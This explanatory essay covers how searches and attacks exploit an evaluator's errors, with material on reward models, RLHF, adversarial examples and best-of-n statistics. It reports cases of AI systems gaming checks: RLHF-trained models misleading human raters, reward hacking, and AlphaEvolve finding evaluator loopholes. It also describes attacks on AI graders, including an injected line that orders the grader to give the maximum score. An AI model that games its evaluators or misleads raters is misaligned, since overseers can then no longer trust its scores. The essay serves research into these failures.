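# Targeted attacks and incidental discovery: how optimization finds an evaluator's errors

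## Two ways of finding an evaluator's mistakes

Many computer systems choose among options by scoring them. Spam filters score emails, chess programs score positions, and chatbots are trained against a model that scores their answers. Anything that scores options, including a human judge, is an evaluator. Every evaluator gets some options wrong, and the ones it overrates can be found in two ways. Someone can look for them deliberately, or a search can keep whatever scores highest, without checking whether the score is right, and arrive at an overrated option by accident. Computer scientists have studied the deliberate approach at length, but how far their findings apply to searches that only select for high scores is disputed.

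Essay-grading software is one example of an evaluator, and testing companies use it widely. On ordinary answers it does about as well as trained human raters, but it can also make errors that few of them would. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) recounts Ravindran and Choi's finding that pasting a second copy of an essay below the first changed the score from an earlier grading program by 0.93 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 6.

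Write V for what an essay is really worth, U for the score it gets, and X for the error. Then

U = V + X.

This is true by definition, since X is the difference between the score and the worth. An essay that deserves a 3 and gets a 4 has an X of 1. Adding a second copy of the text leaves V unchanged or lowers it, so any gain in score comes entirely from X. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the same notation for the errors of models that score chatbot answers.

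V is often hard to determine, and so is X. Walsh and Ivan tried the copying trick on a newer grader built on large language models, using 545 student answers about handling difficult situations with other people. Doubling an answer now lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding one stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average to 3.28. Some of that rise is presumably error, but perhaps not all of it, because the sentence does add a little content.

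### Attackers and selectors

A student who has a bad essay and wants a top grade for it is an attacker, a searcher who wants to find an option the evaluator misjudges. In the equation, the attacker wants a high U and a low V, which means a large X. Another student writes twenty drafts, runs them all through the grader and hands in the one with the highest score. This student is a selector, a searcher who wants a high U regardless of how much of it comes from V and how much from X.

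An attacker can do very well against a grader that looks reliable. For *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), researchers added one line to each of 100 ninth-grade essays, ordering the grader (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) to give the maximum score. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and every essay gained at least 2. The short-answer grader in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) had an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of 0.98 out of 1 on real answers. It still accepted 6%, 19% or 44% of answers written to fool it, depending on the strategy. The most successful strategy was to list as many plausible answers as possible.

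None of this tells us what the student with twenty drafts will hand in. A selector prefers a bad option *a* to a good option *b* only if

X(*a*) − X(*b*) > V(*b*) − V(*a*).

The bad option outscores a better one only if the evaluator's error favors it by more than its shortfall in value. An attacker only needs *a* to score well, whether or not a good essay would score higher.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the difference with a small numerical example. A generator produces outputs A, B and C with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The evaluator's score is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score, and C, the worst output, scores highest. This requires C's spurious score to exceed A's by more than 0.75, because A's higher acceptability gives it a lead of 0.30, and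 0.30 divided by 0.4 is 0.75. If C's spurious advantage were only 0.7, a selector would choose A, the best output, but an attacker would still accept C, which is just as bad as before and scores only 0.02 less than A.

Even when C has the top score, a selector has to draw it before it can choose it, and C turns up in only one draw out of fifty. So a selector exploits an error only when the error is the easiest route to a high score, which depends on both how much the error adds to the score and how readily the search reaches it.

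### Adversarial examples, and a trap in the word "targeted"

The essays with the planted order are what computer scientists call adversarial examples. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt a definition from earlier work by Ian Goodfellow and others, under which an adversarial example is any input that someone builds on purpose to make a model go wrong. This definition depends on the attacker's intent, not the size of the change. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a small change to an input that the model had handled correctly. The narrower use goes back to an early finding that image classifiers gave a different label after a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice. Gilmer and colleagues think real attackers have many more options, including submitting any input they like.

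The same essay can therefore be an adversarial example if one student wrote it to exploit the evaluator's mistake, and an honest accident if another wrote it without that intent. However, *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) applies "adversarial" to plans that a planning program finds on its own, without an attacker.

In the technical literature, an attack is "targeted" if it has to force one particular wrong answer, such as getting a classifier to label a photo of a cat as a dog. If any label except "cat" will do, the attack is untargeted. In the contrast between attackers and selectors, "targeted attack" has its everyday meaning of hunting for errors on purpose, so it covers both attacks on the cat photo.

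### Reward models, RLHF and KL divergence

For language models, the most studied evaluator of this kind is the reward model, a network that developers train on human comparisons to score a language model's outputs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of one comparison. The question is who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the human annotator prefers that answer. Training fits the scores to many such choices under the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depend only on the gap between their scores:

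P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(*a*) − r(*b*))).

A gap of 1 between two options' scores means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring option is preferred, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change these probabilities, so a reward model's errors can only be defined by comparing options.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the reward model to work. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good human-written answers. They then train the reward model, and finally run a reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts the language model (the "policy", in this role) so that its answers score higher. If developers maximized the score alone, the policy could drift far from where it started and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. So they commonly subtract a penalty, and the policy π maximizes

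average reward − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the model before this last stage and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the reference model gives a certain answer one time in eight and the policy always gives it, the divergence is log 8, or about 2.1 nats. A policy can give answers that are very unlikely under the reference model and still have a small divergence, as long as it gives them rarely. For an answer that the reference model gives one time in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats if the policy always gives it, but only about 0.08 nats if the policy gives it one time in a hundred.

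The best policy under this penalty multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/τ). Among outputs A, B and C, C has the top score but starts out 24.5 times rarer than A. The policy produces C more often than A only when the penalty strength τ is below about 0.31 times the gap between their rewards.

A reward model's error also has more than one source. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether people under time pressure rate it correct, and how a model trained to imitate those people would score it. X therefore includes both the raters' mistakes and the model's failures to match the raters. The paper also distinguishes misleading behaviour that researchers induce on purpose from that produced by ordinary training, which is close to the split between attackers and selectors.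 On a reading-comprehension test, the paper found that RLHF raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41% to 65%, while correctness barely changed.

That result is in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the stories the questions were about. The policy saw extracts so short that 86–88% of the questions had no answer in them, so it could hardly get a high score by answering correctly. With the full stories, a newer model and a few other repairs, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking did not reappear, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They repeated only one of the settings and did not rerun the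 human study.

### Four differences between searchers

Attackers and selectors in published experiments usually differ in more than their goals. A typical attacker also has access to the evaluator's internals, submits inputs that nobody would write by accident, and improves on its last attempt. If an attacker finds worse errors than a selector does, any of these differences might be the reason.

The goal does seem to matter a great deal. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) change little besides the goal. They took a larger "gold" reward model as the truth, trained a smaller target model on its labels, and used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same language model against the target. The selector was trained only to score well on the target, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The attacker was trained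 to score well on the target while scoring badly on a second reward model. An attack counted as a success if the target preferred an answer that the gold model ranked lower. The attacker succeeded on about 99% of 128 prompts and the selector on about 8%. The selector's answers were often good ones with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Against three leading reward models, with people as judges, the attacker succeeded 79–100% of the time and the selector 18–24%. The comparison is imperfect because the second reward model gave the attacker a hint about V that the selector neither had nor needed. This may be unavoidable, since aiming for low V requires some estimate of V.

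Searchers also differ in their access to the evaluator. A white-box searcher sees the evaluator's internals and can compute gradients, which show how the score responds to small changes in the input. A score-only searcher submits options and sees only their scores. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) run both kinds of attack inside one search procedure, which tries 256 edited texts per step for up to 512 steps. One version uses gradients to propose word swaps. Others try random typos, or replacements that are plausible according to a language model, and use only the scores to choose which edits to keep.

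Searchers also differ in which options they can reach. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that reward hacking mostly stays within meaningful text, though a direct attack doesn't have to. But permission to use more options doesn't guarantee a better score. In *Review Arcade* (2026), a language model rewrote research papers over ten rounds to raise their scores from an AI reviewer. When told to leave the content basically unchanged, it raised the scores of 36% of the papers and lowered those of 22%. When explicitly allowed to fabricate evidence, it produced no substantial increase, which surprised the experimenters.

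Finally, methods differ in whether each try builds on the last. Best-of-n, the method of the student with twenty drafts, draws n independent options and keeps the top scorer. In RLHF, each step starts from the policy produced by the previous step. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared the two methods and found that best-of-n stays very close to the starting model. Even 60,000 draws amount to only about 10 nats of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same improvement. They warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods, since a policy can move a long way in directions unrelated to the reward.

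Here is where five common searchers fall.

| Searcher | Goal | Access | Reach | Builds on earlier tries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attacker | A misjudged option | Internals and gradients | Often edits to a given input, sometimes any input | Yes |
| Score-only hill-climber | Usually the highest score, though attackers use the method too | Scores | Whatever its edits can produce | Yes |
| Best-of-n | The highest score | Scores | What the generator already produces | No |
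| RLHF policy | The highest score, less any KL penalty | Scores | Starts at the reference model and drifts away | Yes |
| Planner | The highest predicted value | Scores or gradients, depending on the method | Any sequence of available actions | Usually |

The RLHF policy is hard to classify. Tamber and colleagues call it an "adaptive adversary", and it does improve against the evaluator step by step, as a gradient attacker does, but its goal is that of a selector.

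AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is an example of the hill-climber. A language model rewrites computer programs, an evaluator scores the results, and the better programs become the starting point for the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran it on 67 mathematical problems and sometimes got loopholes that scored well, though nobody had asked for them, instead of solutions. One source of loopholes was an evaluator that checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold for the whole function, such as being positive everywhere.

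A planner searches over sequences of actions. Its evaluator includes a world model, a learned simulator that predicts their results. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) says that the search often proposes actions unlike those in the simulator's training data, where its predictions go wrong, and that small errors accumulate as the simulation runs forward. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* measures the damage by carrying out the plan after every round of a single search and counting the problems where an earlier plan works but the final plan fails despite its better score.

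## Rare random errors and the nearest error

An evaluator can judge almost every input correctly and still have an error very close to each one. Random sampling will almost never find these errors, but a white-box attacker can often reach one in a few steps. Most research on this gap concerns image classifiers, because the distance between two images is easy to measure. An image is a list of numbers, one for each color value of each pixel, scaled from 0 to 1. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers.

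### The distance formula

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) begins with a linear model, the simplest kind of classifier. The model multiplies each number in the image by a weight, adds up the results, and gives one label if the total is above a threshold and another if it is below. The border between the two labels is therefore flat. If the model labels an image correctly, and we consider only changes too small to alter what the image shows, then every changed image on the far side of the border is an error. The nearest error is at a distance d from the original image, in the direction perpendicular to the border.

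Now add noise to the image, by changing every number by an independent random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the border can carry the image across. Sideways movement leaves the model's total unchanged. The noise in any single direction also follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so the share μ of noisy copies that the model gets wrong is the chance that one such variable exceeds d:

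μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable comes out below t. Solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For error rates under one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative, so d comes out positive.

The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this formula, but it does affect how far the noise moves the image. Every dimension adds its own random change, so a typical noisy copy lies at a distance of σ times the square root of the number of dimensions from the original. Ford and colleagues consider a model with an error rate of 1% in noise of σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is at distance 0.23. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, have 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. A typical noisy copy of one therefore lies at a distance of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.54. The model gets 99% of those copies right, but there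 is an error 24 times closer to the original. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would lie at 0.17, which is closer than the nearest error.

Noise of length 5.54 visibly alters an image, changing each color value by about 25 steps on the usual scale of 255. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly, shifts each value by about one step, which is too small to see.

Lowering the error rate moves the nearest error away very slowly:

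| Error rate in noise | Average number of random draws to hit an error | Distance to the nearest error, with σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000,000,000 | 0.60 |

Between the first row and the third, the number of draws the random sampler needs goes up ten thousand times, while the distance only doubles. The tail of the normal distribution shrinks roughly like e^(−d²/2σ²), so a little extra distance makes an error far less probable. An attacker who can see the gradient knows which way the border lies, and for a linear model one step in that direction is enough, so the extra distance adds almost no work. A random sampler moves nearly parallel to the border, although enough draws will make even a rare error likely to turn up.

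### Evaluators that aren't linear

For normally distributed noise, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far away any evaluator with a given error rate can keep its errors. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, trace the inequality to work by Sudakov and Tsirelson in 1974 and Borell in 1975. It is related to the old result that a circle is the shortest fence around a given area, with probability in place of area and a half-space (everything on one side of a flat border) in place of the circle. Of all the error sets that random noise hits with probability μ, the half-space is the one that stays farthest from the other noisy images.

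It follows that for any evaluator whose error rate μ on the noisy images is below one half, at least half of those images have an error within −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This is the same expression as in the linear case, but here it is an upper limit, and it applies to the noisy images. The clean image could still be far from any error. For example, an evaluator might err only on images more than 5.71 away from the clean one. In noise of σ = 0.1, its error rate is 1%, and a typical noisy image has an error about 0.16 away, which is within the limit of 0.23.

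Whether clean images have errors close by depends on the shape of the evaluator's border, which has to be measured. Ford and colleagues measured it for three networks trained on CIFAR-10 and two trained on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the gradient while staying within a set distance of the start. For most images, the distance to the nearest error they found was close to what the linear formula predicted. For example, an ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photo "miniature poodle". The linear formula put the nearest "poodle" image at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189, while typical noisy copies lay at about 31. When any wrong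 label counted, PGD found an error at 0.024.

These distances are only the shortest that PGD could find, so the true ones may be smaller. The network that departed most from the line was a CIFAR-10 network that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images along with ordinary ones. Its errors were farther away than the formula predicts. But when Ford and colleagues ran PGD from noisy images instead of clean ones, all five networks came close to the limit set by the inequality. Most of the gain from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 came with a lower error rate in noise.

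Another adversarially trained network, this one trained on handwritten digits, broke the pattern. It withstood small changes but was less accurate in noise than an ordinary network (78.2% against 96.9%, at σ = 0.3). Earlier work had found that such a network can learn to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes and makes the border far from flat. So a low error rate in noise and a distant nearest error usually go together, but an evaluator can have one without the other.

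Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn the formula into a guarantee by changing the evaluator. Their classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If a share p of the copies get that label, every image within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) gets the same result. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the formula again gives 0.23, now as a safe distance. A flat border is the worst case here because it lets the vote flip at the shortest distance. The protection lowers accuracy, since the network has to classify images under heavy noise. On ImageNet, the version with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of images correctly, and the method could certify a correct answer out to a distance of 0.5 for 49%.

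### Staying on the data distribution

Most evaluators get their inputs from a source such as people's cameras or a language model's answers, rather than being given images with random noise on every pixel. This source is called the data distribution. Researchers often picture the inputs it can produce as a thin surface, the "data manifold", inside the much larger space of all possible inputs. According to an old hypothesis, adversarial examples lie off this surface, where the evaluator has learned nothing from training. If that is right, a selector that only chooses among options from the data distribution should be safe from them.

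Two experiments with artificial data test the hypothesis, and they seem to disagree. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell whether a point was on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. After 50 million training points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then ran an attack that had to stay on the sphere, so every point it tried was a valid input with a known right answer. The attack found errors an average of 0.18 from its starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

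A simpler network in the same study helps explain how this can happen. It could be perfect only if each of its 500 coefficients lay in a certain range. With a limited training set, most of them ended up outside that range. The mistakes in the coefficients canceled out for almost every random point, but an attacker can choose a point where they all add up. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack on the original network found no errors, though this doesn't prove there were none.

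An attacker can find errors without leaving the data distribution. A selector that drew 20 million options at random from these spheres would probably have found none.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, got a more reassuring result with images that people can also judge. Each 60 × 60 image in their Squiggles dataset shows a curve, and the task is to say whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a list of 1,200 random numbers, called its latent code. The program also computes the right answer from the curve, so the labels are certain and the supply of labeled images is unlimited. They trained a standard network on 66 million images without repeating any, and it scored 98.75% on new ones.

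They then attacked it in two ways. In the pixel-space attack, PGD could change any pixel as long as the total change had a length of at most 0.15, which is very hard to see. Accuracy fell to 12.86%. In the latent-space attack, PGD could change only the latent code, so every image it produced was one the program could have drawn, and the program recomputed the right answer after each attack. They tried nine sizes of change, from about 0.02 to 4.8, and the most damaging, 0.075, left accuracy at 94.8%. (The 0.075 and the 0.15 can't be compared, because distances between codes and distances between images are in different units.) Larger changes to the code did less harm, because they often changed the right answer or made the curve easier to read.

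The errors that remained were also of a different kind. Kindermans and Staats estimated each curve's distance from the true boundary by how much its code had to change before the right answer changed. About 6% of ordinary curves were within the smallest distance they tested, compared with 53% of the curves that the network got wrong without any attack. Errors from the latent-space attack were closer to the boundary than typical curves but farther from it than mistakes made without an attack, and many of these latent-space errors look ambiguous to a person. The pixel-space attack worked on almost any curve, including ones with a big, obvious loop.

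As a further check, they trained a network on images with added pixel noise of σ = 0.08. This noise has a typical length of 4.8, so an attack of length 0.15 now stayed well within the range of images the network had learned from. Accuracy under the pixel-space attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors again lay close to the true boundary.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they covered very different distances. On the inner sphere, one coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 0.045, so errors at 0.18 are about four standard deviations away. Most of the numbers in a Squiggles code have a standard deviation of 1, and the most damaging attack moved the code by less than a tenth of that. With an error rate of 1.25%, the isoperimetric inequality guarantees only that there is an error within about 2.2 (treating the whole code as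 normally distributed, which is true of three quarters of it). The difference in distance can't be the whole explanation, because the larger attacks did no better. Kindermans and Staats point to another difference, the gap between the spheres. No point on either sphere is a borderline case, so no error there is excusable.

For a selector that chooses only among typical options, the relevant figure in the Squiggles experiment is the 98.75%. The program would practically never draw the images that the pixel-space attack produced, so best-of-n over its output can't pick them, however well they would score. The errors it could pick are mostly on curves where the right answer is nearly a toss-up. If reward models behaved the same way, a selector's mistakes would tend to be choices between options of similar worth, but no experiment on classifying curves has shown that they do.

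This is only limited reassurance, for two reasons. An error rate of 1.25% is high for a search that draws hundreds of options, especially because the search keeps the one with the highest score. The protection also lasts only as long as the options come from the same source. A policy in RLHF changes what it produces as training goes on, and a planner may combine actions in ways that nobody has tried.

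### How much carries over to natural images

Squiggles is a small, clean problem with two answers. The network needed far more data than is available for most real tasks, and with about 33,000 images instead of 66 million it reached only 89.35% accuracy. When Kindermans and Staats repeated the experiment with 120 × 120 images, the network became more accurate and the latent-space attack did even less damage, lowering accuracy from 99.59% to 98.62%. But the ordinary network became more vulnerable in pixel space, and noise training protected slightly less well against an attack with the same change per pixel. Kindermans and Staats expect adversarial examples to persist even with a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet.

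Networks trained on photographs seem to leave a lot of room for errors outside the data distribution. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network classified the image as, say, a cat with at least 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured how many dimensions the resulting images filled. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class fill only 10 to 20. Almost all the "cats" looked like static. A set that fills nearly every dimension passes close to every image, which would explain why a tiny change can turn a picture of anything into a "cat". Across 18 networks, those that withstood attacks better had lower-dimensional sets for "cat" and the other classes,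 but even the most robust networks had sets that filled about 250 dimensions.

This seems to be due more to the networks than to photographs. Prescott and colleagues estimated that a CIFAR-10 classifier that made some errors, but arranged them as well as possible, could withstand attacks on more than 93% of images when no color value may change by more than 8/255. One of the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined withstood attacks on 71% under that limit. Training may not be the cause either. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that image networks with random weights typically have adversarial examples about as close as they could possibly be, and that a single gradient step finds them. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues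 (2026) trained 192 networks on the same kinds of pictures at four resolutions and found that the change needed per pixel shrinks as resolution rises. They leave open whether geometry or network design is responsible.

It's less clear that classifiers of natural images make few errors on the data distribution itself. Some unaltered photographs fool classifiers, and ImageNet-A is a collection of them. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports a counterpart of the latent-space attack that uses the latent code of an image generator trained on photographs. The attack cut the accuracy of ordinary networks to 3.41% on CIFAR-10 and 0.26% on ImageNet, about as low as pixel-space attacks did. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of the Squiggles result.

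The comparison may not be fair, though. A trained generator only approximates the distribution of real photographs, so some of its images may lie off it. An attack might also change the right answer. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports that attacks that had to stay close to an estimated data manifold needed significantly larger changes than attacks that had to leave it. One of the attacks that stayed close turned a plane into a "bird" by recoloring it and shortening its wings. Xiao and colleagues told their generator which class to draw, to keep the right answer fixed, but unlike the Squiggles program, they could not recompute the answer after the attack. Some of the errors they counted may have been pictures whose right answer had changed.

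## The statistics of picking the best of n

The option an evaluator scores highest will tend to be overrated, even if the evaluator is right on average and nobody is trying to fool it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, an analyst estimates the values of three options, all worth exactly zero. The errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so an analyst who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85.

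Each of the three estimates is unbiased. The disappointment comes from selecting the highest one, because an option with an error of +1 is more likely to win than one with an error of −1. In U = V + X, the error X averages zero over all options but more than zero over the winners.

The analyst was disappointed but lost nothing by the choice, since the other two options were also worth zero. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that when the true values are spaced 1 apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22 because of an error in the simulation). At a spacing of 3, the analyst is right 98% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.07. So the winning score is most inflated when the options are close in true value, which is also when a wrong choice loses the least value.

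### How much of the gain is real

Best-of-n is the same procedure with more options. Its gain depends on how large the largest of n random draws tends to be, which is a question in order statistics. For a standard normal distribution, the chance that one draw exceeds t shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2), so about n · e^(−t²/2) of n draws exceed t. This number falls to one at t = √(2 ln n), so the largest draw should be near there. Its true average is a bit lower, because the tail is thinner than this formula implies, but the ratio of the two approaches 1 as n grows.

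Suppose that the value V and the error X are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Their variances add, so the score has a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.118. The best of 1,000 options therefore scores about 3.24 × 1.118 = 3.62 above average. V contributes 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in scores. For normal variables, this is also the share of a high score that is true value, on average. The winner therefore has about 2.90 of true value and 0.72 of error.

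| n | Average maximum of n standard normal draws | √(2 ln n) | Value of the winner | Error of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 4.35 | 1.09 |

Blind selection still yields mostly value here. Selection with a perfect evaluator would have yielded an option worth 3.24, so the errors reduced the selected option's value by only 0.34. An attacker who could see the errors and picked the most overrated of the same 1,000 options would get one with an average error of 1.62 and no more value than a random pick.

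Even a bad evaluator helps under these assumptions. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, twice that of the value, the best of 1,000 has on average 1.45 of value and 5.80 of error. Its score is mostly error, but it is still much better than a random option, and its value keeps rising with n. This depends on the errors being normal and independent of the value. With heavy-tailed errors, which produce extreme values far more often than a normal distribution does, the winner's value may not keep rising.

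Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction to the estimates. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, it multiplies every score (measured from the average) by 0.8. This lowers the winner's score from 3.62 to 2.90, which is its true value on average, so the winner no longer disappoints on average. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change which option comes first, so the correction improves the choice only when some options are harder to judge than others. For example, a score of 3.5 whose error has a standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 1.75, while a score of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks to 2.4 and wins.

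### A rare flaw that outscores everything

Many small errors behave very differently from one large error that hardly ever occurs. Suppose that one output in 10,000 contains a flaw that makes the evaluator score it above every honest output. Best-of-n then picks a flawed output whenever it draws one. If p is the probability of the flaw, this happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

When n is far below 1/p, the probability of drawing at least one flawed output is close to np, so doubling n roughly doubles it. At n = 1/p it reaches about 63%. As n grows further, it levels off near 100%, because drawing another flawed output makes no difference once the set already contains one.

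The next table combines this with the normal errors from before, on the assumption that a flawed output is worth no more than an average one.

| n | Chance of picking a flawed output | Average value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.22 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.62 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.27 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.00 |

The average value peaks a little below 1,000 draws, long before the flaw becomes likely. After that, the extra risk outweighs the small gains from searching further. If flawed outputs were harmful instead of average, the peak would come earlier.

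A flawed output has to score very high for this to happen. Suppose flawed outputs always score 3. About 0.36% of honest outputs score higher, and these are 36 times as common as flawed outputs. The selector rarely draws a flawed output when n is small, and when n is large it almost always draws an honest one that scores higher, so the chance of picking a flawed output never exceeds about 1%. To win reliably at 10,000 draws, a flawed output needs a score well above 4.3, the average top score among that many honest outputs. An attacker who knows the flaw can avoid this competition by writing a flawed output and submitting it alone.

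The threshold near 1/p also explains how testing can miss a flaw. Say a developer tries best-of-100 on 50 prompts, for a total of 5,000 draws. There's a 61% chance that none of them is flawed. If the developer then switches to best-of-10,000, most of the answers will be flawed. With 95% confidence, m draws without a failure rule out only flaws more common than about 3/m. For 5,000 draws, that is 6 in 10,000, so a flaw several times as common as the one in the example could still have gone undetected.

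Keeping n small doesn't remove the problem if people use the system often enough. Best-of-100 on a million prompts takes 100 million draws and returns about 10,000 flawed answers, or 1% of the total. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the flaw does.

### How far best-of-n moves from the generator

Researchers often describe the strength of selection by its KL divergence from the generator instead of by n. For best-of-n, the usual formula is

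KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score below a given output. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. For the best of n draws, the density is n · uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws all have to score lower. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first, averaged over the best of n draws. This equals ln n + (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 1,000, it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats.

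*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most raise the better output's probability from one half to one, a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula in effect assumes that the generator never produces the same output twice. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 100 and δ = one in a million, that is 0.02 nats, so the formula should be accurate for long texts and moderate n.

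Beirami and colleagues also show that the winner outscores a fresh draw from the generator at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 99.9% for n = 1,000. Even when the winner has the higher score, it may be worth less than the fresh draw.

For rare flaws, a simpler limit is more useful than KL. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any output by at most n, because it can only return an output that appeared among its n draws. Best-of-100 therefore picks the one-in-10,000 flaw at most 1% of the time. A limit on KL alone gives much weaker protection. At n = 100 the formula gives 3.6 nats, and another policy with the same divergence could produce the flaw 47% of the time. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different search methods, and this example supports their warning.

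### Forecasting failures from smaller tests

A developer who knew p could estimate how much selection is safe. But p varies from prompt to prompt, and the worst prompts may account for most of the risk.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to predict failures that a test was too small to show. They consider a chatbot that answers each prompt once, so there's no selection among answers, but the arithmetic is nearly the same. If prompt i produces a harmful answer with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n prompts is

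1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

A test of this kind usually has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions a day. Jones and colleagues measure pᵢ, the probability of a harmful answer to prompt i, which can be above zero even if the model refused every time they looked. They take the ten highest values in the test, transform them as −ln(−ln p), plot them against the logarithm of how rare such a value is, and fit a straight line. They then extend the line to forecast the highest pᵢ in a much larger set. Extreme-value theory, the study of how maxima behave, gives some reason to expect a straight line but doesn't guarantee one.

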